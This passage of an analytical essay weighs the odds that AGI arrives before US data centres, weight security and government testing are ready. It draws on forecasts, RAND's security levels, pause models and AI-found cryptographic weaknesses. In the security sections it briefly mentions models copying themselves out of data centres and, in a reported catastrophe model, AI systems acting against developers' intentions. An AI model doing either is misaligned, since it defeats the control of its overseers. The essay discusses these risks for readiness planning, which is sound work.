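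Other ways of filling the gaps give somewhat different answers. If the experts think the yearly chance starts near zero and rises steadily until 2039, their result falls from 4% to 1%. Replacing the midpoint of the AI Futures Project's range with its two ends gives 50% and 71%. The year-end figures also make every result slightly too low, because AGI could arrive in March, when the infrastructure will be less ready than in December. Averaging the chances at the start and end of each year adds one to five percentage points.

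The assumption that the infrastructure will certainly be ready after 2032 has little effect on the results for the two earlier forecasts, but a large effect on the panel's. If there were a 5% chance that the United States never met the threshold, perhaps because voters had permanently turned against data centres, the panel's result would nearly double, to 7%.

### Changing the schedule and the threshold

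Suppose construction runs a year ahead of these assumptions or a year behind them. The two-year range is about as wide as the gap between the faster and slower trends for the first 5 GW site. The table below also tries two other thresholds, with their own assumed chances:

- The lower one is 25 GW in total and one 2 GW site. The chance of being unready is 10% at the end of 2027, 3% a year later and zero after that.
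- The higher one is 100 GW in total and one 10 GW site. The chance of being unready is 100% at the end of 2027, 80% at the end of 2030 and 50% at the end of 2032, and it falls to 6% by the end of 2036.

| What counts as ready | Expert panel | Metaculus | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW and a 2 GW site | 0.2% | 2% | 5% |
| 50 GW and a 5 GW site, a year early | 2% | 23% | 43% |
| 50 GW and a 5 GW site, as assumed | 4% | 35% | 61% |
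| 50 GW and a 5 GW site, a year late | 5% | 44% | 70% |
| 100 GW and a 10 GW site | 9% | 56% | 80% |

At the 50 GW threshold, shifting construction by two years changes the probability that capability comes first by at most 27 percentage points, while changing the AGI forecast changes it by 57. The AGI forecast has the larger effect because AGI forecasts differ by decades and construction forecasts by only a couple of years, not because the formula gives AGI more weight. Better data on building sites would therefore do little to settle which comes first.

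The threshold can matter as much as the AGI forecast. With a 2 GW threshold, even the AI Futures Project's forecast gives only a 5% chance that capability comes first, because Colossus 2 should reach that size in early 2027. Counting January and February as unready would raise this to roughly 12%. With a 10 GW threshold, the same forecast gives 80%. People who expect AGI in a year and people who expect it in decades could agree that the country will be ready if they had the 2 GW site in mind.

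If a country has no prospect of a 5 GW site before 2033, the construction forecast is unnecessary. The probability that capability comes first is at least the probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2032, which is 9% according to the panel, 59% according to Metaculus and 84% according to the AI Futures Project. Most countries are in this position, almost certainly including Britain.

### Mistakes in choosing the inputs

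Under the assumptions above, there is a 35% chance that AGI will arrive before the infrastructure is ready. The infrastructure has an even chance of being ready by about October 2029, 13 months before the Metaculus median for AGI, but comparing the medians isn't enough because both dates could easily be off by several years.

Mixing definitions of AGI can distort the result more. Replacing the Metaculus forecast for a "general" system with the one for a "weakly general" system would raise the result from 35% to about 50% through the change of definition alone, even after removing the part of the "weakly general" forecast that lies in the past. It would be a similar mistake to compare the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher with the date for 50 GW of data centres. That much capacity is useful mainly for running AI across the whole economy, and a company can automate its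 own research with far less.

The average of the three results, 33%, isn't the probability of any particular event, because the forecasters weren't all guessing the date of the same one. The panel's AGI has to be on sale at a limited price, and the Metaculus version has to assemble a model car.

Using the conditional 25% by 2039 from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* without converting it to an unconditional probability raises the panel's result only from 4% to 5%. The AI Futures Project's condition matters more. Its forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so anyone who expects a slowdown would need a number lower than its 61%.

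Sarma and colleagues report that a question's framing can move estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. If the panel's forecast of 20% by 2039 were 20% by 2029 instead, the calculated probability that capability comes first would rise from 4% to 15%. Forecasts also change quickly. In February 2026, Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Filling in the other years from 2027 onwards in the same way gives a result of 20%, compared with 35% for the October forecast. By mid-November the Metaculus median had moved to April 2030, which would raise the result to about 37% if the other quoted dates stayed the same.

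The panel's 4% is probably too low, though it's hard to say by how much. Todd found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated recent progress, and a new model nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast for time horizons while the survey was still open. But those errors concerned software and benchmarks, and the panel's definition of AGI also requires mastery of every other office job. For a milestone that strict, an estimate well below the Metaculus 35% seems reasonable.

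### Links between the two dates

The calculation so far assumes that the two dates are independent. The most obvious link between them is that AGI may need the new sites. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that more compute drives improvements in AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody can build AGI until the threshold has been met, in which case capability can't come first. If the forecasters had overlooked this possibility entirely, all three results would halve, to about 2%, 17% and 30%.

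Forecasters have already considered that AGI may need the new sites. Metaculus users cite grid delays and permits as factors in their forecasts, and the AI Futures Project models compute explicitly. If their forecasts already allow for this possibility, their early dates must come mostly from cases in which AGI doesn't need the sites. Halving the result would then count the possibility twice.

There is a limit to how far any link can lower the result if the forecasts themselves are right. Metaculus gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and the assumed chance that the infrastructure is ready by then is 5%. Even if every one of the ready cases is also a case with AGI, that leaves 15% in which AGI has arrived and the infrastructure is unready. In general, for any year y:

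P(capability first) ≥ P(AGI by y) − P(ready by y)

P(capability first) ≤ P(AGI by y) + P(unready at y)

The second line holds because capability can come first only if AGI arrives by year y or the infrastructure is still unready then. Choosing the year that gives the tightest limit produces these ranges:

| Forecast | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 4% | 0% | 11% |
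| Metaculus | 35% | 15% | 63% |
| AI Futures Project | 61% | 45% | 87% |

The ranges for the panel and the AI Futures Project don't overlap, and no theory about how AGI depends on data centres can reconcile them. Either at least one forecast is wrong under its own definition of AGI, or the forecasts differ because their definitions do. Someone who is confident that AGI needs a 5 GW site and accepts the assumed schedule has to reject the AI Futures Project's forecast rather than adjust it.

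Before AGI arrives, weaker AI systems might also speed up construction by helping engineers design sites, prepare permit applications and schedule work. If they bring readiness forward by a year whenever AGI arrives in 2028 or later, but there is too little time for them to help in 2027, the Metaculus result falls from 35% to 28%, the AI Futures Project's from 61% to 55% and the panel's from 4% to 3%. The effect is modest because so much of the risk in the earlier forecasts is concentrated in 2027. A year may also be optimistic, since preparing permit applications faster doesn't shorten the wait for a hearing or a gas turbine. AGI itself might build infrastructure much faster, which would shorten the period of being unready but couldn't change which came first.

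A downturn would probably delay both AGI and construction, but only the difference between the two delays affects the probability that AGI comes first. If a crash delays each by two years, their order stays the same. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a crash that delays construction by a year more than AGI. The Metaculus result would be 44% instead of 35% if that crash happened, so the overall result rises by about two points. If the crash instead delays AGI more, for example because half-built sites still get finished while companies cut their research budgets, the overall result falls by about two points.

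*AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, a 2025 essay, explains why one shock could slow both AI capability and infrastructure. It argues that only a belief in AGI can explain how much companies such as Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave are investing, so spending on data centres implies a probability of AGI. If investors lost that belief, there would be less money for construction and for large training runs at the same time. The essay also claimed that progress was tapering off and that the dream of AGI was cooling, which events have since contradicted. Its point about the shared source of money still holds, though companies now have much more revenue from AI than they did then.

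Policy, however, can delay AI without delaying construction. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that companies use to improve their models' capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the runaway phase of AI-driven research by a year. If AGI also came a year later and data centres went up on schedule, the AI Futures Project's result would fall from 61% to 43%, the same as if construction were a year early.

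These adjustments are guesses because forecasters mostly predict each date separately. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how a timeline would change under different levels of investment. The most useful question for this calculation would be how likely AGI is to arrive in 2028 if no site has reached 5 GW by then. A few such answers would remove the need to assume independence.

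### When the hardware comes first

If AGI arrives after the infrastructure is ready, a large stock of chips will already exist. This is called a compute overhang, or hardware overhang. A new capability can then be used at large scale as soon as someone finds it, instead of spreading gradually as companies build data centres.

Facility power of 50 GW provides about 38 GW of IT power, which would run roughly 45 million H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Colossus 2. If each AI worker used one H100, as in the earlier illustration, those chips could run 45 million AI workers within days of the discovery, equal in number to about a quarter of the American workforce. The chips would have other work to do, but their owners could switch many of them to whatever earned the most.

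A country can have an overhang without meeting the threshold. With 40 GW of data centres, it would be unready by the definition above but could still run tens of millions of AI workers. Unreadiness and an overhang can occur together, for instance if there are enough chips for a sudden expansion but too few for everyone who wants to use them.

One reason to fear an overhang is that it lets more people build dangerous systems. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that abundant, cheap hardware would increase the number of organisations able to create superintelligence, and that in the worst case anyone with a personal computer could do it. One possible remedy is for large, well-funded developers to buy the best hardware early, so that one of them builds superintelligence first. But according to the paper, this might speed up AI and leave less time to make it safe. Large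 developers seem to have done roughly this since the paper was published. Few companies can afford gigawatt sites, so the worry about small teams applies more to later years, when better algorithms and cheaper chips may let many others catch up.

An overhang is also an advantage for whoever owns it. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI improves, this lead provides more speed and manpower, because the same chips can run more AI researchers, more experiments at once, and more AI workers in the economy or the armed forces. On this view, a large stock of chips makes a country safer if its rivals lack one. But it doesn't make AGI arrive more gradually, and even the leading country could struggle to control a sudden expansion.

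The other main fear is that AI progress would become too fast. Suppose a government or an agreement between companies stops AI research for a year while construction continues. Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) explains that installed compute keeps growing whatever a paused developer does, so the developer reaches each later level of capability with more chips. If the pause ends suddenly, research restarts at a much higher speed.

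*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates whether this makes a pause counterproductive. It models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, which lasts 18 months at full speed. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. A developer that pauses for a year therefore returns with four times as much compute, which doubles its research speed.

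The danger in the model comes from two sources. One is the time the world spends with an AI system of a given capability, since more time gives the system more chances to act against its developers' intentions. The other is each step to a more capable system, whose properties nobody yet knows. The steps are the same with or without a pause. A pause adds time at the current level, but research is faster afterwards, so the world spends less time at every later and more dangerous level.

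Gan finds that a one-year pause at the very start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points from 75%, even if safety researchers learn nothing useful in the meantime. The extra time with a fairly weak model adds little risk, and moving quickly past the stronger models removes more. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the paused model is by then dangerous itself.

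The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured any of these dangers. The more important weakness is the assumption that a step is equally risky at any speed. If taking the steps twice as fast made each one more dangerous, for example because developers had less time to test a model before using it to build the next, the overhang could cancel the benefit of an early pause. Gan notes that people who worry about an overhang have exactly this in mind. The AI Futures Project also warns that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff when an international agreement ends.

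The same model suggests a way to avoid the sudden restart. After a year's pause, a developer could follow its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers. The extra chips speed up progress only if the developer is free to put them back into capability research.

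## Whether security and public oversight will be ready

The probabilities in the last section cover only electricity and chips. A 5 GW site would meet that threshold even if a foreign intelligence service could copy every model there, or if officials first saw a new model on the day of its release. Security and testing also take time to develop. The strongest security is unlikely to exist by 2027, when the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher.

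### Why a copied model is so valuable

Training turns a developer's spending on chips, data and research into one set of numbers, the model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Developing a frontier model now costs billions. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, although only part of that went to training.

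Copying a model costs almost nothing. RAND estimates that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives, and that running such a model in 2024 cost under $5 per million tokens. Someone who steals a model also escapes the developer's monitoring and restrictions.

Even a thief with few chips could do a lot with a stolen model. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to run 20 million AI researchers. At that rate, a thief with a model of that quality and a hundredth of OpenAI's compute could run 200,000, far more than the number of human researchers at any AI company.

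### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal AI model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers each could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
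| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

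From level 4 upwards, RAND doesn't trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The limit on outgoing data shows why. If the weights take up two terabytes (1.6 × 10¹³ bits), a thief could copy them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. If the only cable out of the room carried one megabit per second, the copy would take 185 days, and malicious software couldn't make the cable any faster.

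That cable would still carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second, enough for a sizeable research team but far too few for the public. OpenAI's 10 trillion tokens a day amount to about 3.7 gigabits per second, and a thief could steal the weights over a connection that fast in a little over an hour. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such bandwidth limits, which some considered extremely useful and others thought would do little for security and badly disrupt legitimate use.

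The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more fundamentally about the top two levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. A company that met every requirement of level 5 would have followed the best available advice, but that might not be enough.

### What the highest level requires

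In 2024 RAND judged level 5 impossible at the time and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A non-profit task force that includes engineers from AI companies has since published a first draft of detailed requirements for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The hypothetical attacker in the draft has the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

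Under the draft, the developer works on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights stay in separate enclaves inside that network, where computers run only code that staff have tested and signed. The building follows US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, including shielding to stop equipment from leaking radio signals. Nobody enters the most sensitive areas alone. These barriers would also hinder an AI model that tried to copy itself out, though the draft has no measures aimed specifically at that.

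Developers have to plan much of this before construction starts. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a company can't add these capabilities quickly once the need becomes urgent. The chips are a particular problem. They should protect the model even when an attacker controls the server around them, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of this protection. Chip makers need years to develop such features, so a developer has to ask for them while the next generation is still being designed.

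Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the levels, is slightly more open to converting existing sites. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the government study which facilities it could adapt, but says that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a determined major state. Hyperion and Fairwater Wisconsin, the giant sites due in 2028, are already under construction, and developers will presumably train models there well into the 2030s. If the sites' designs leave out the shielding and the enclaves, a developer that wants level 5 in 2029 will have to rebuild part of the site or move its most sensitive models to a smaller site.

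Nevo's plan allows for such a move. The government would first build small pilot sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, a model whose importance became clear only after training could be moved to one of these sites. Full-scale secure data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

The draft standard also conflicts with how developers expect to keep scaling. Each enclave must sit in a single facility, and someone must physically carry large data transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. Training across several campuses requires constant data exchange, so Thiergart and colleagues say it may be infeasible under this rule. Yet a 5 GW run in 2028 would probably need linked campuses. Unless researchers find a way to train across campuses that meets the standard's security goals, a developer will have to choose between the largest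 possible run and the best possible security.

### Whether level 5 will come in time

The task force wants companies to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029. If no company reaches level 5 before the end of 2028, the chance that AGI comes first is at least the chance that AGI arrives by then. Based on the yearly figures in the last section, that minimum is 3% for the expert panel, 32% for Metaculus and 60% for the AI Futures Project. The true figures would be higher, since the option could arrive late and companies might not use it once they have it.

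Thiergart and colleagues describe a company approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for level 5 security. That milestone may come before AGI, and OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028. The task force plans for a company to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. If progress is already about twice as fast as it used to be, as METR estimates for Anthropic, those six months would bring as much progress as a year used to, while the company still had weaker protection.

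The companies have reasons to delay the strictest security measures. These measures slow researchers down, and RAND's experts could not agree on whether a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. Nevo therefore recommends developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them. This makes sense for software and staff vetting but works less well for buildings, because keeping the option open requires paying for a different design from the start.

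### Where the leading companies stand

Developers don't publish their security levels, so the best public evidence is second-hand. In December 2026 the Financial Times cited security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the same report as placing them below level 3.

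Two anonymous sources are weak evidence for an exact level, particularly as RAND did not intend its benchmarks as a formal standard. Still, the general picture is plausible. In 2024, the Institute for Progress (IFP) projected 5 GW clusters and considered level 4 ambitious but attainable for the next generation of clusters. If the report is right, the companies have since built much larger clusters and are still at least one level short of level 4.

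Competition helps explain the shortfall. Nevo argues that a company bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and that a company will fall behind its rivals if it invests heavily in security and they do not. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) concludes that Washington should treat AI companies' security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

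Securing a model's weights would not protect everything of value, because another company can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Distillation requires access to the model's answers, which a developer has to give its customers anyway.

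Research ideas are even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can give some of them away. This is why Lifland and colleagues are more confident that China could steal a training recipe than the weights. But a thief with only the recipe must still pay for the training run, which takes time and many chips. Protecting the weights preserves this delay even when the ideas have leaked.

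### What the government can test before release

Public oversight requires the authority to stop a release and the ability to tell whether stopping it is justified. The US government showed in 2026 that it had the authority, but there is much less public evidence about whether it can make that judgment.

An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model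 Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing which tests officials run, what result would block a release or whether the agencies have enough specialists. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of dangerous capabilities and how to elicit them would help attackers. There seems to be less reason to withhold the number of models tested or the procedure for appealing against a decision.

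Thirty days is also a short time for testing. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying only how much AI was speeding up research. Government testers would have less than half that time to look for several kinds of danger, though they could save time by preparing standard tests in advance.

A test tied to release may come too late. A company could use a superhuman AI researcher internally for months before selling it, or never sell it at all, and weights are as easy to steal before release as after it. During that period the government would depend on what the developer chose to report. OpenAI, for example, announced in September that its Astra model had reached the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company also chose how to respond, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would initially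 restrict the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

In August, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, and that hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services and Microsoft among the signatories. Some signatories sell security products, which is a reason to discount the warning a little.

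Much of the internet's security relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. A web browser and a bank can agree on a secret key in public because an eavesdropper would have to solve such a problem to find the key. If someone discovers a faster way to solve these problems, everyone may have to replace the method rather than just patch their software.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public. They have told the US government about them but have not named any algorithm and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't judge how serious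 the weaknesses are.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already published replacement standards, called "post-quantum" because they are designed to resist future quantum computers. These use different mathematics, and the companies say the new weaknesses don't affect them. Both companies had planned to finish switching several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

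Official timetables from before the discovery are much slower. A 2022 White House memorandum set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible from federal systems by 2035. NIST's 2024 draft transition plan would disallow the vulnerable public-key methods after 2035. In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised large organisations and operators of critical infrastructure to finish their most urgent changes by 2031 and the rest by 2035. If those dates stood, Anthropic and OpenAI would be ready about four years before Britain's most urgent systems and eight years before the last ones.

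The US government is now pressing for more speed. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two notices of 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. The two notices are compatible if the danger is serious but will take time to reach most people. Two AI companies can replace their own software quickly, but a water utility may depend on equipment that its manufacturer no longer updates. Switching to new encryption late also does not protect old messages, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a method is available.

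The discovery is weak evidence that AGI is close. Cryptography is a branch of mathematics, where AI was already strong, and it's unclear from the statement how much of the work the models did by themselves. The federal notice calls the firms "SI companies", short for Super Intelligence, but the name isn't a finding about what their models can do. Neither the discovery nor the notice helps predict when AI will be able to do every office job.

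It is better evidence about readiness. A system that falls well short of the expert panel's AGI can still make a defence obsolete years before its users planned to replace it. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that a third with similar models could do the same and tell nobody. This case was also fairly lucky, because NIST had spent years preparing for a different threat, quantum computers, and the replacement happened to work against this one too. For other dangerous abilities, such as help with designing a pathogen, there may be no finished defence ready to adopt.

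Even the new cryptography could have flaws. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, though it affected no production systems. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought this was the best time for AI to become good at such attacks, because the world is still choosing its new methods and can discard the weak ones. Discarding them will get harder as organisations complete the switch, and the December announcement gives them good reason to hurry.

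## The case for urgent government action and the objections

Companies and governments are now hurrying to replace encryption that they had expected to use for years. Software is fairly quick to replace, but power stations and chip factories take much longer to build. Some people therefore argue that governments should start preparing for AGI well before it arrives. Their argument goes like this:

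1. AGI may arrive within a few years.
2. Power stations, data centres, chip factories and secure facilities take years to build.
3. Companies acting alone will not build enough of them in time, on home soil and safe from foreign spies.
4. The government must therefore act before anyone knows when AGI will arrive.

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, but hardly anyone disputes that infrastructure takes years to build. It is less clear that companies need the government's help to build it. The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that building faster brings the infrastructure forward by more than it brings AGI forward.

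### Where the argument came from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had just fired, made the argument famous in June 2024. He predicted that AI would be "smarter than you or I" by the end of the decade, according to The Free Press. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he assumed that the largest training clusters would keep growing about threefold a year. He therefore forecast clusters of 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030, when a single cluster would use more than a fifth of American electricity. The 2026 forecast was good, if anything too low, since Colossus 2 has about 1.7 GW of facility power. The 2028 forecast looks about three times too high.

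Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be the main constraint and called the obstacles "entirely self-made". He blamed climate commitments, permits, utility regulation and environmental reviews. He estimated that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new gas wells, which 40 rigs could drill in under a year, and gas power plants costing about $100 billion. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach credits him with seeing early how much power and gas would matter. But Dubach also reports that the wait for large turbines reached six years, and repealing regulations doesn't reduce manufacturers' backlog of orders.

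He also argued for building at home on national security grounds. If American permits took too long, companies would build in the Middle East, where a government could steal a model's weights or seize the whole site. He compared making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting the data centre abroad to storing nuclear weapons there.

The Institute for Progress turned this into a policy programme. It projected that AI data centres worldwide could need more than 130 GW of additional power by 2030, while American generation would grow by only 30 GW. It concluded that most new AI capacity would have to be built abroad if these trends continued. This hasn't happened so far. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), estimates that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters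 in 2025.

IFP's case for government action is stronger on security, because competition discourages companies from paying for the best protection. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* proposes that the government speed up permits and help finance new kinds of power plant in areas meant for clusters of at least 5 GW. In return, companies that build there would have to invest in security. IFP also wants the president to streamline permits and relieve shortages of equipment such as gas turbines by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national defence.

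People close to government were discussing these ideas. ChinaTalk's *Energy* features an interview with two of IFP's directors and Ben Della Rocca, who helped write the Biden administration's order on AI infrastructure. IFP thought the order made land available without fixing the permitting process, set security requirements too low, and was wrong to require clean energy only.

Speed and security can also conflict. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that existing supply chains could carry Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices into the most sensitive data centres. Moving those supply chains to the United States would take years that the country "may not have". A government therefore has to choose between building quickly with some suspect parts and waiting for trusted ones.

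### Counting back from 2028

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) gave the argument a deadline of 2028, starting with how much power the country would need that year. Several outside forecasts put the need for American AI at 50 GW or more. One of them was from RAND, which forecast 117 GW worldwide, and the United States accounted for almost half of global data centre consumption. Anthropic expected a handful of American companies each to need about 5 GW for their largest training runs, or 20 to 25 GW in total.

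It then worked backwards. A gigawatt-scale data centre could take up to two years to build, and developers need nearly all their approvals before they start:

latest approval = date of operation − construction time = 2028 − 2 = 2026

In July 2025 that left at most 17 months, and many of the approvals usually take longer. Anthropic said that connecting a new power plant takes four to six years, and that completing a new transmission line takes more than ten on average. It proposed measures the executive branch could take without Congress, such as leasing federal land to avoid local zoning or carrying out one environmental review to cover many data centres.

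New permit reforms can now add almost no capacity in 2028, because on Anthropic's schedule a site that receives its last approval in January 2027 opens in January 2029. The largest site expected by mid-2028 falls well short of 5 GW, though companies could still reach the 50 GW total with many smaller sites.

Some projects beat the schedule. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that OpenAI got power to the first phase of Stargate Abilene in 13 months, and that nearly 500 MW was running at New Carlisle within 18 months. At Abilene's speed, a site could be approved in November 2027 and still open in 2028. But Abilene's first phase had only 147 MW, so building at that speed would help reach the 50 GW total much more than it would help complete a 5 GW training site.

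### What can still be ready in time

The next table assumes work begins in January 2027. It uses Anthropic's construction times, Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate for on-site power, and the lead times for chip factories and power plants given earlier. The nuclear estimate comes from Arnab Datta of IFP, who said on a Lawfare podcast that building the supply chain and workforce could take a decade.

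| Project | Usual time | Ready | In time for AGI in |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site power for a data centre | 1 to 2 years | 2028 or early 2029 | 2030 or 2040 |
| Large data centre with its permits | 2 years | Early 2029 | 2030 or 2040 |
| Transformers and circuit breakers from American factories | About 3 years | Early 2030 | 2030 or 2040 |
| New advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years | 2031 | 2040 |
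| New power plant on the grid | 5 years | 2032 | 2040 |
| New transmission line | Over 10 years | 2037 or later | 2040, if all goes well |
| Nuclear supply chain | Perhaps 10 years | About 2037 | 2040, but with few new plants |

None of these would be ready for AGI in 2027. By then, a government could agree on early access to models, hire people to test them, tighten staff vetting and replace its most exposed encryption. It probably couldn't rely on new laws. Amodei (2026) points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from "an amusing toy" to something as capable as a country of geniuses.

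The government could also get electricity for AI at short notice by diverting existing supply from other users. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the government may have to put AI ahead of other uses, and that the Defense Production Act gives it the power to do so.

The earlier probability calculation for 50 GW and one 5 GW site gives a rough limit on the benefit of faster approvals. If construction takes two years, sites approved in 2027 can help only if AGI arrives in 2029 or later. The next table therefore takes the probability that AGI arrives before the infrastructure is ready and splits it by AGI's arrival date.

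| Forecast | Capability first, total | AGI in 2027 or 2028 | AGI in 2029 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 4% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Metaculus | 35% | 28% | 7% |
| AI Futures Project | 61% | 55% | 6% |

New approvals would lower the total by at most seven percentage points, even if they removed all the risk in the last column. People who expect AGI soonest have slightly less reason to support faster permits than people who accept the Metaculus forecast, because most of the risk they expect comes too early for new sites to help. The limit would be higher if the threshold were 100 GW, because the country would be unready for longer, or if the government could speed up sites already under construction.

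### The same timelines, the opposite conclusion

By contrast, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project conclude from their forecast that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is extremely urgent to pause AI development or slow it substantially. Ideally, they think, the whole industry would pause and governments would then negotiate an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to make such a system reliably do what its developers intend, and that using an unreliable one to build its own successors would be disastrous. In their view, the country mainly lacks time for safety research, which new data centres can't provide.

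In July, the AI Futures Project described the agreement it wants in a scenario called *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The plan delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. It also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a term modelled on nuclear deterrence. The project stresses that the plan is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have come in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

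Some company leaders have moved partway towards this position. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks can keep up. In November, he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he had also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic.

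In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This differs from a pause because they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

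An industry-wide limit on AI models requires an agreed measure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss, so a company that had reached the limit could still make its model more capable through reinforcement learning.

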